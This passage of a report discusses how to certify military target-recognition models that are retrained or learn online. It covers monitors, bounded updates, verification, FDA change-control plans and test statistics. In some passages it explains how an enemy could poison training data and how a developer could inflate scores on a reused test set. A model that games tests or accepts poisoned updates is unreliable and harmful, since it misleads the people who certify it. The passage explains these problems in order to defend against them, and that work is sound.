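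*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes in more detail a taxiing monitor that was tested in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre of the runway. The monitor combines this estimate with the image, the aircraft's recent movement and a check for unusual images, then calculates the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. It can forecast about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds.

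The monitor was most valuable when the network was unreliable. In one overcast test, a network trained in clear weather recognised only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centre. The monitor recognised 99% of them, but raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was well placed. Asaadi and colleagues built the monitor from about 37,000 simulated images for which they knew the aircraft's true position. A targeting monitor would need an equally reliable record of what each vehicle was.

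The taxiing network had finished training before the tests. Asaadi and colleagues warn that online learning can invalidate an assurance case that officials have already accepted. They think software can recalculate probabilities during a mission, but the written argument should change between missions because its purpose is to convince people. A person would then still have to approve the release of any learning that affects the argument.

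Later work has extended the method to slow changes in how people use a system. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give an example in which operators delay switching off the camera system so that more aircraft can use the runway. The change seems safe because nothing goes wrong, but the risk has risen above the approved level. They would detect this with safety indicators, such as a limit of one runway excursion per million taxi operations.

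An indicator like that takes a long time to show whether the rate has changed. If the true rate doubled to two per million, there would still be a 41% chance of at most one departure in the next million operations. Denney and Pai therefore add indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the camera system should have disconnected but did not. *ACCESS* (2024) applies a similar idea to an underwater vehicle, whose software re-evaluates during the mission whether its sensors are reliable enough to support the safety argument.

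### Proving that an update cannot do much harm

Monitors detect a bad update after it has happened. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a way to calculate in advance how far a model's weights can move without its accuracy on earlier tasks falling below a chosen level. Any update within those limits is acceptable, whatever data or training method produced it.

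A classifier with two weights illustrates the method. Let its score for an image be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ describe the image and a positive score means "tank". The approved weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A picture of a tank with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 1, which is correct. Now let w₁ vary between 1.5 and 2.5, and w₂ between −1.4 and −0.6. The lowest possible score is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, so the answer stays correct for every permitted pair of weights. If retraining would reduce w₁ to 1.2, the software sets it to 1.5 instead.

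For a real network, the software calculates the worst case over many test images and searches for the largest region that meets the requirement. It also needs a margin because the test images are only a sample. With N independent test images, the measured worst-case accuracy must exceed the required level by

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

to give a confidence of 1 − β. For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy requires a measured worst case of at least 93.9%.

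This method improves on the limits used in adaptive flight controllers because the software derives the limits on the weights from the model's behaviour. It also prevents catastrophic forgetting from exceeding a known amount, whereas the Navy's stored test set can reveal forgetting only after retraining.

Confining a model to the permitted region may leave it little room to learn. In one experiment on digits, a confined model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers had a few examples of that task beforehand, they could choose a more useful region, and average accuracy rose to 73%. Armed forces may not have examples of an enemy's next disguise. The calculations also become looser as networks get deeper, so the first layers can be effectively frozen. The experiments used small networks or changed only the last layer of a larger one.

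The guarantee covers average accuracy on old tasks, and an average may hide a dangerous change. If ambulances make up 2% of the test images, a model could misidentify every one of them and still satisfy a requirement of 95% accuracy. Engineers could reduce this danger by setting a separate requirement for ambulances and allowing only updates that meet both, but that would leave even less room for learning.

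### Rechecking a changed network faster

Other researchers accept that the network will change and try to make it quicker to verify again. A verifier can prove, for example, that no small change in a given picture's brightness will alter the network's answer. It calculates bounds on the network's output and, if they are too loose to settle the question, splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. After even a small update to the network, the verifier normally has to start over.

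*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that saves the pattern of splits from the first proof, then reuses the helpful ones to verify the changed network. In a small worked example, verification takes nine calculations from scratch but three with an improved version of the old pattern. In larger tests, the method was on average 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions.

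Progress since then has been uneven. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved on that method for networks that violate the requirement, but only matched it for those that satisfy it. That improvement is still useful, since a certifier wants to reject a faulty update quickly. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied a related way of reusing proofs, across repeated checks of one unchanged network, and found that the benefit varied widely and sometimes disappeared. Its new method, which stops reusing proofs when reuse is unlikely to help, was 13% faster on average than the existing proof-reuse method.

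These gains are too small to allow verification during a typical flight. If a full check takes an hour, a 2.4-fold speedup reduces that to 25 minutes, but the patrol munition discussed earlier changes its classifier every ten minutes. The methods are better suited to field retraining, where engineers can wait for the result before releasing a version.

Certifiers also need a precise property to prove. *Revisiting Differential Verification* considers whether a network that engineers have shrunk and retrained behaves equivalently to the validated original. Equivalence is a good test when an update should change nothing important. But when engineers retrain a classifier to recognise tanks covered in tyres, they want its behaviour to change, and nobody can write an exact formula for which objects are tanks.

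### Whether a system can adapt in time

The latest results on controllers that learn by trial and error are less encouraging than the work on proofs. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods in three simulated environments whose conditions changed. The methods generally failed to keep controllers within safety limits while also preserving what they had already learned. A military controller would have to do both, since a drone that adapts to a damaged wing must still be able to fly normally after repairs.

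The Navy's trials showed that conditions may change faster than a system can learn. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the ability to adapt in time as a safety condition in its own right. It criticises safety filters that wait for a dangerous action before intervening.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes software that forecasts how conditions will change and estimates how fast a controller would have to adapt. If the controller probably can't adapt that fast, the software makes it behave more cautiously before the change. In a simulated motorway merge, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed limits did, while performance remained competitive. The result depends on the software assessing conditions correctly.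 It could do this fairly well for gradually worsening weather, but an enemy may change tactics without warning.

### Failures that a monitor cannot detect

Every monitor relies on some signal that accompanies failure. The Navy's software uses unfamiliar images and low confidence as its signals, but a classifier can be confidently wrong about a familiar image. If engineers have retrained the classifier on tanks covered in tyres, a farm trailer loaded with tyres may look much like its training images. The experts could all classify the trailer as a tank and the autoencoder could reconstruct the image accurately, so the software would raise no alarm.

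Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more unusual images but cause too many false alarms. If a camera takes ten images a second and 1% of ordinary ones trigger an alarm, the crew will get 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can instead average the signal over several minutes, as many systems for detecting changes in data do. This works for gradual changes such as nightfall, but one strange vehicle among thousands of ordinary images will barely affect the average.

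Correct labels would reveal these errors, but such labels are scarce in combat, so the Navy's software has to rely on its trust scores. The scores correlated with accuracy on rotated digits. That correlation is most likely to break down when the model has learned something false, because retraining on its own confident mistakes will make it more confident in them.

A force could have analysts label a random sample of 300 images after each mission. If they found no mistakes, that would be enough to show an error rate below about 1%. But the analysts would need better information than the model had, such as a closer photograph or a report from someone on the ground. If they could confirm the correct labels for only 50 images a day, the check would take six days. That may be fast enough for a model that is updated monthly, but not for one that changes during every flight.

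### When the enemy supplies the training data

These difficulties get worse when an enemy tries to corrupt the model, for example with decoys. Much of the work on certification leaves out such attacks. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) argues that deployed models should adapt and therefore need new certification methods, but it assumes for the sake of argument that the data is legitimate.

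Screening the data helps, especially against damaged files, obvious fakes and wrong labels. But research on poisoned data has shown that examples can pass screening and still make a model behave harmfully. Screening usually checks each example separately, so it can miss patterns across the whole collection that affect training. Real photographs with correct labels can also mislead a model if an enemy has arranged what the camera sees. Certifiers should therefore test the resulting model even when the data passes screening, because a clean screening report is evidence only about the data.

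The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offers some protection against poisoned updates because it guarantees that average accuracy on the old tasks will not fall below the certified level, even if an enemy chooses all the new data. But the guarantee does not cover what the model learns about new tasks. If a force retrains its classifier to recognise a new vehicle using footage the enemy has manipulated, the model might identify every old vehicle correctly and still learn a false rule for the new one.

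Field retraining gives analysts time to compare that footage with other sources, leave out anything suspicious and test the new model on images the enemy could not have influenced. The supervisor of the Navy's prototype could check an update in a similar way only if they had trustworthy test results and time to examine them. If the approval requirement is switched off, a poisoned update could take effect as soon as it passes the software's own tests.

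## Approving updates in advance and testing each one

A force that retrains a classifier every week has to decide every week whether to release the new version. Medical regulators have a similar problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves predetermined change control plans, which are the closest civilian equivalent to a licence for a system to keep learning. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

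### What the FDA approves

Manufacturers normally need the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The exception covers every kind of device, according to FDA slides on the law.

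The FDA explained what it expects from AI developers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. The guidance is advisory. It recommends a plan with three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and how it should affect the device's performance
- a modification protocol, which specifies how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release it
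- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting about as many real emergencies as the original version. If a retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without applying to the FDA again. In another scenario, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan included no way to test predictions.

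The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it with the original would catch the kind of gradual drift that a munition could accumulate over many small updates. If a planned change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized.

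### Whether updates can be automatic

The guidance covers both updates that people release and updates that software makes by itself, which amount to online learning. But the FDA promises only to "consider" plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. A plan must still state whether updates are automatic, how often they will occur, and whether every device will get the same update or each will adapt to its own hospital. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the current edition of the guidance.

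Online learning is permitted in principle but has not become common. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", or frozen. In June 2026 GE HealthCare (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines parts of the body on scans for radiotherapy planning. The clearance includes a change control plan. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026), the plan should help the company add models for more parts of the body and more types of scan. This resembles field retraining because the company introduces the new models.

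Other regulators are adopting the idea. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of medical regulators has published final guidance on such plans for software. The forum assumes that the device's intended use will stay the same.

### The European rule

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128 clarifies that this includes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

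Europe therefore accepts online learning more explicitly than the FDA does, but Article 43(4) doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes. A provider might write only that accuracy will stay above 95%, then argue that this covers any weights that meet that threshold. Such a plan would do little to help detect a dangerous change that leaves average accuracy above 95%.

Most providers have no experience with Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)), but a defence ministry could choose to copy the rule.

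### A change plan for a target recogniser

Suppose an armed drone has approval to attack three types of armoured vehicle, and its developer wants to retrain the recognition model every week. A plan that follows the FDA's approach might look like this.

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Recognise the three approved vehicle types in new weather or under new camouflage |
| Changes that need fresh approval | Add a target type, lower the confidence needed to attack, or use a different munition or area |
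| Data | Independent analysts label footage from at least two sources and keep some flights for testing only |
| Tests | Mistake fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and find nearly as many tanks as the approved version |
| Release | A named officer approves each version and can restore the previous one |
| Impact assessment | Consider whether a year of new camouflage could teach the model to accept almost any cluttered vehicle |

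Lawyers and senior reviewers could use the plan to agree in advance which changes make a weapon "substantially" different or require a new legal review. For example, if the enemy put tyres on its tanks, the developer could retrain the model under the plan, but would need new approval to lower the model's confidence threshold.

The tests should also have separate pass marks for rare but serious errors, such as attacks on ambulances. But each pass mark needs its own test images, and pictures of ambulances near a front line may be scarce.

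### What does not carry over from medicine

Secrecy prevents the public from checking a military system's update plan. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, leaving out trade secrets. If an army published the same information, an enemy would learn which disguises the army expected and how many errors it would tolerate. Officials with security clearance could review the plan instead, but they might work for the same ministry that wants the weapon.

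The FDA can ask for a short list of specific changes because a manufacturer can usually foresee what it will want to improve. In war, many updates respond to changes the enemy makes, and the enemy has good reason to choose ones the plan left out. A plan that listed only paint and netting as disguises would not cover tyres, while one that listed "any new appearance" would cover them but give reviewers little idea of what they had approved.

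Medical developers can often check whether their software was right, for example by using a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious patch of skin was cancer. But militaries may be unable to reach a destroyed vehicle and inspect it. The FDA calls the best available answer the reference standard, and asks whether it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the software. For a target recogniser, it often would be, because the analysts who supply the answer may have only the drone's own blurred picture to look at. Suppose the model mistakes 20 of 3,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, and analysts make the same mistake on 15 of those 20. The test would then record only 5 errors, making the error rate appear to be below 2 in 1,000 when it is really almost 7 in 1,000.

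An army therefore needs test vehicles whose identity it already knows. It could film its own vehicles, captured ones and hired lorries. That would give testers reliable labels, but the footage would look less like combat.

### How many trials one version needs

Let p be the highest failure rate that reviewers will accept. If the model's true rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that this chance is no more than 5%:

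n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up, this gives 299 trials for a limit of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. A model exactly at the limit would still pass one in 20 of these tests.

The calculation assumes that testers choose the number of trials beforehand, recognise every failure and test a single fixed version. It also assumes that the trials are independent and come from conditions like those of use. If testers photograph each vehicle ten times, the pictures are not independent. For a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the results for pictures of the same vehicle, a standard correction divides the number of pictures by

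1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

so 2,995 pictures would be worth only about 545 independent ones.

Testers must not keep repeating a failed test until the model passes, because a model whose failure rate is exactly at the allowed limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. To allow a single failure, they have to plan for it from the start and run about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995.

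### The bill for weekly updates

A plan that covers a year has to limit the chance that any bad version passes, so 95% confidence in each test isn't enough. If all 52 versions had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would pass a test of 2,995 trials is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

To keep the chance for the whole year below 5%, testers can divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each allows about 0.1%. The number of trials per version becomes

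n = ln(0.05/52) / ln(1 − p)

This correction works even if the versions resemble one another.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials for a single version | Trials for each of 52 versions | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 692 | 35,984 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,944 | 361,088 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,467 | 3,612,284 |

If officials approve every version separately and stand ready to withdraw it, it is reasonable to require confidence only in the current version, since a commander uses only one at a time. In that case, 2,995 trials a week are enough, or about 156,000 a year. But if officials approve a year of updates in advance, they are accepting the risk of the whole series, so they should use the larger number.

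Whether 6,944 trials are practical depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one image and an analyst takes a minute to label it, the work takes about 116 hours, or about a week for three people. If a trial is a flight, a team flying ten a day would need almost two years to test one week's version. The Navy's reported six-day update would then have little effect on when the new model could enter service.

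Strict tests also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit in the middle row, has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For 6,944 trials the chance is only 50%, so the force would discard half of its weekly updates even though they easily met the requirement. Testers could avoid this by allowing a few failures, but they would then need even more trials.

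Testing every update is impractical for systems that learn online. The fleet of patrol munitions discussed earlier makes 1,440 updates a day. Showing that every update keeps the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 10,300 trials per update, or almost 15 million a day. So officials would have to test the learning process as a whole or limit what it can change.

### Simulated trials

A computer can run millions of simulated encounters overnight, and it has a record of the correct answer in each because engineers placed the vehicles. Simulation also makes it easy to concentrate on rare conditions, such as fog. But it measures the failure rate in the simulated world, which may differ from the rate in the real one.

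Suppose 1 in 100 civilian vehicles near the front is a trailer loaded with tyres, and the simulation contains no such trailers. If the model mistakes every one of them for a tank, it misidentifies at least 1 in 100 civilian vehicles there. It could still pass ten million simulated trials without an error, and a larger simulation that also left out the trailers would only make testers more confident in the wrong error rate.

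Simulation is safer for rejecting versions than for accepting them. A model that attacks simulated ambulances probably has a real fault, or at least deserves a closer look before anyone tests it on real images. Versions that pass still need trials on real footage. Screening updates this way would save the effort of testing obviously bad ones, but it wouldn't reduce the 6,944 trials needed for a version the force wants to use.

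### Using the same test images again

If testers use one set of images for the whole year, developers may gradually fit their models to it, even if they never see the images, because the scores reveal information about them. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

A developer can raise its score on a reused test without improving the system. Suppose a test asks whether each of 1,000 images shows a tank. A developer submits 100 sets of random guesses, which all score close to 50%. The developer reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets. The combined answers score about 60% on this test but would still be right only half the time on new images. A weapons company is unlikely to do this deliberately, but engineers who keep whichever changes raise the score will slowly do something similar.

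*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a defence for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the old score stands, so entrants learn nothing from small, lucky gains.

The Ladder has a drawback too, because it can require a very large test set. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples must grow in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring slower-growing terms, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the permitted error in the score. If twelve companies shared a test set, as could happen on Ukraine's training platform, they would need twelve times as many examples as one company. Halving ε multiplies the number by eight. For ε = 0.001, 1/ε³ is a billion. The Ladder is therefore useful for ranking models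 by overall accuracy but impractical for showing that a model almost never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts a practice from ordinary software development, in which a program automatically tests every change before accepting it. A developer writes a condition for release, such as requiring the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. The software then calculates how many labelled examples the test needs. Renggli and colleagues give about 2,000 labels per test as practical for measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.9% reliability. For some common conditions, their methods reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100.

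Part of the saving comes from labelling only the examples on which the old and new models disagree. If two versions of a recogniser give the same answer on 99% of 7,000 new images, analysts have to label just 70. They can then tell which version is better, but they don't learn about mistakes the two versions share, such as calling a trailer a tank, because nobody checks the images on which they agree.

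Renggli and colleagues also account for what developers learn from a simple pass or fail. After 52 tests there are 2⁵² possible sequences of results, and a developer could respond to each with a different model. To be safe against all of them, testers can divide the permitted 5% by 2⁵². For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the zero-failure formula then gives

n = ln(0.05/2⁵²) / ln(0.999) ≈ 39,000

One set of 39,000 images could therefore replace the 361,000 new ones. But a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 2% chance of getting through all 39,000 without an error, so testers would have to allow some errors and collect a larger set.

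Testers could use fewer images by keeping each set of 6,944 until a version fails, then replacing it. While every version passes, the results give developers no information for tailoring later versions to the test images, so the original correction for 52 tests is enough. If four versions failed in a year, testers would need five sets, or about 35,000 images. They could give each retired set to the developers as training data.

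Testing each update on the same secret images works only if the developers receive no scores, pictures or hints about why a version failed. The images also become outdated as the enemy changes how it disguises its vehicles. A model could keep passing a test made in January because the test contains none of the vehicles it would meet in June.

### Credit from earlier versions

If last week's model passed its tests and this week's is nearly identical, retesting from scratch seems wasteful. Testers can treat the old results as partial evidence about the new version, but they need a reason to believe that the update did little harm.

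A short test of an update is good at ruling out large faults but not small ones. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an update left the error rate at 1 in 1,000, but think there is a 10% chance that it introduced a fault and raised the rate to 1 in 100. After 300 trials without an error, a tenth of the usual number, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the fault from 10% to about 0.7%. If the possible fault would raise the rate only to 3 in 1,000, the same 300 trials reduce its probability only to about 6%.

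The answer also depends on the engineers' 90% confidence. If they had been only 50% sure, the probability of the larger fault after 300 clean trials would be about 6% instead of 0.7%. They might base their confidence on a history of harmless updates, but that history is weak evidence about an update made in response to a new enemy disguise. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important in safety arguments, and they look for ways to turn an expert's limited confidence into a cautious claim. A weapons reviewer could apply the same principle by asking how bad the result would be if the engineers' confidence were misplaced.

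In the United States, many manufacturers get a new medical device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan approved in advance, the U.S. Code allows comparison only with the version the FDA cleared before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a later application. A military plan could follow the same rule, so that the combined result of 52 small updates would not become the new standard without a separate review.

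### Failures too rare to test for

None of these reductions in testing is enough when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish that software fails only once in ten million to a billion hours. They also find that far too much testing is still needed with reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults. This method suits retrained models even less well, because retraining can bring back a fault that an earlier version no longer had.

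Butler and Finelli also question whether separately written programs can provide the missing assurance by checking one another, because the programs may not fail independently. The same objection applies to a frozen guard that vetoes a classifier's mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If engineers begin with no view of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A recogniser that has passed 2,995 trials would therefore have roughly an even chance of making at least one mistake in its next 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles, a number that a fleet might reach in a week.

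Measurement is still worth pursuing. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Because quantification is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Testers can check a target recogniser against a weekly error limit of 1 in 1,000 if they have enough independent, correctly labelled images. For a limit of 1 in a million, a team that labelled 6,944 images a week would need more than eight years to test one version.
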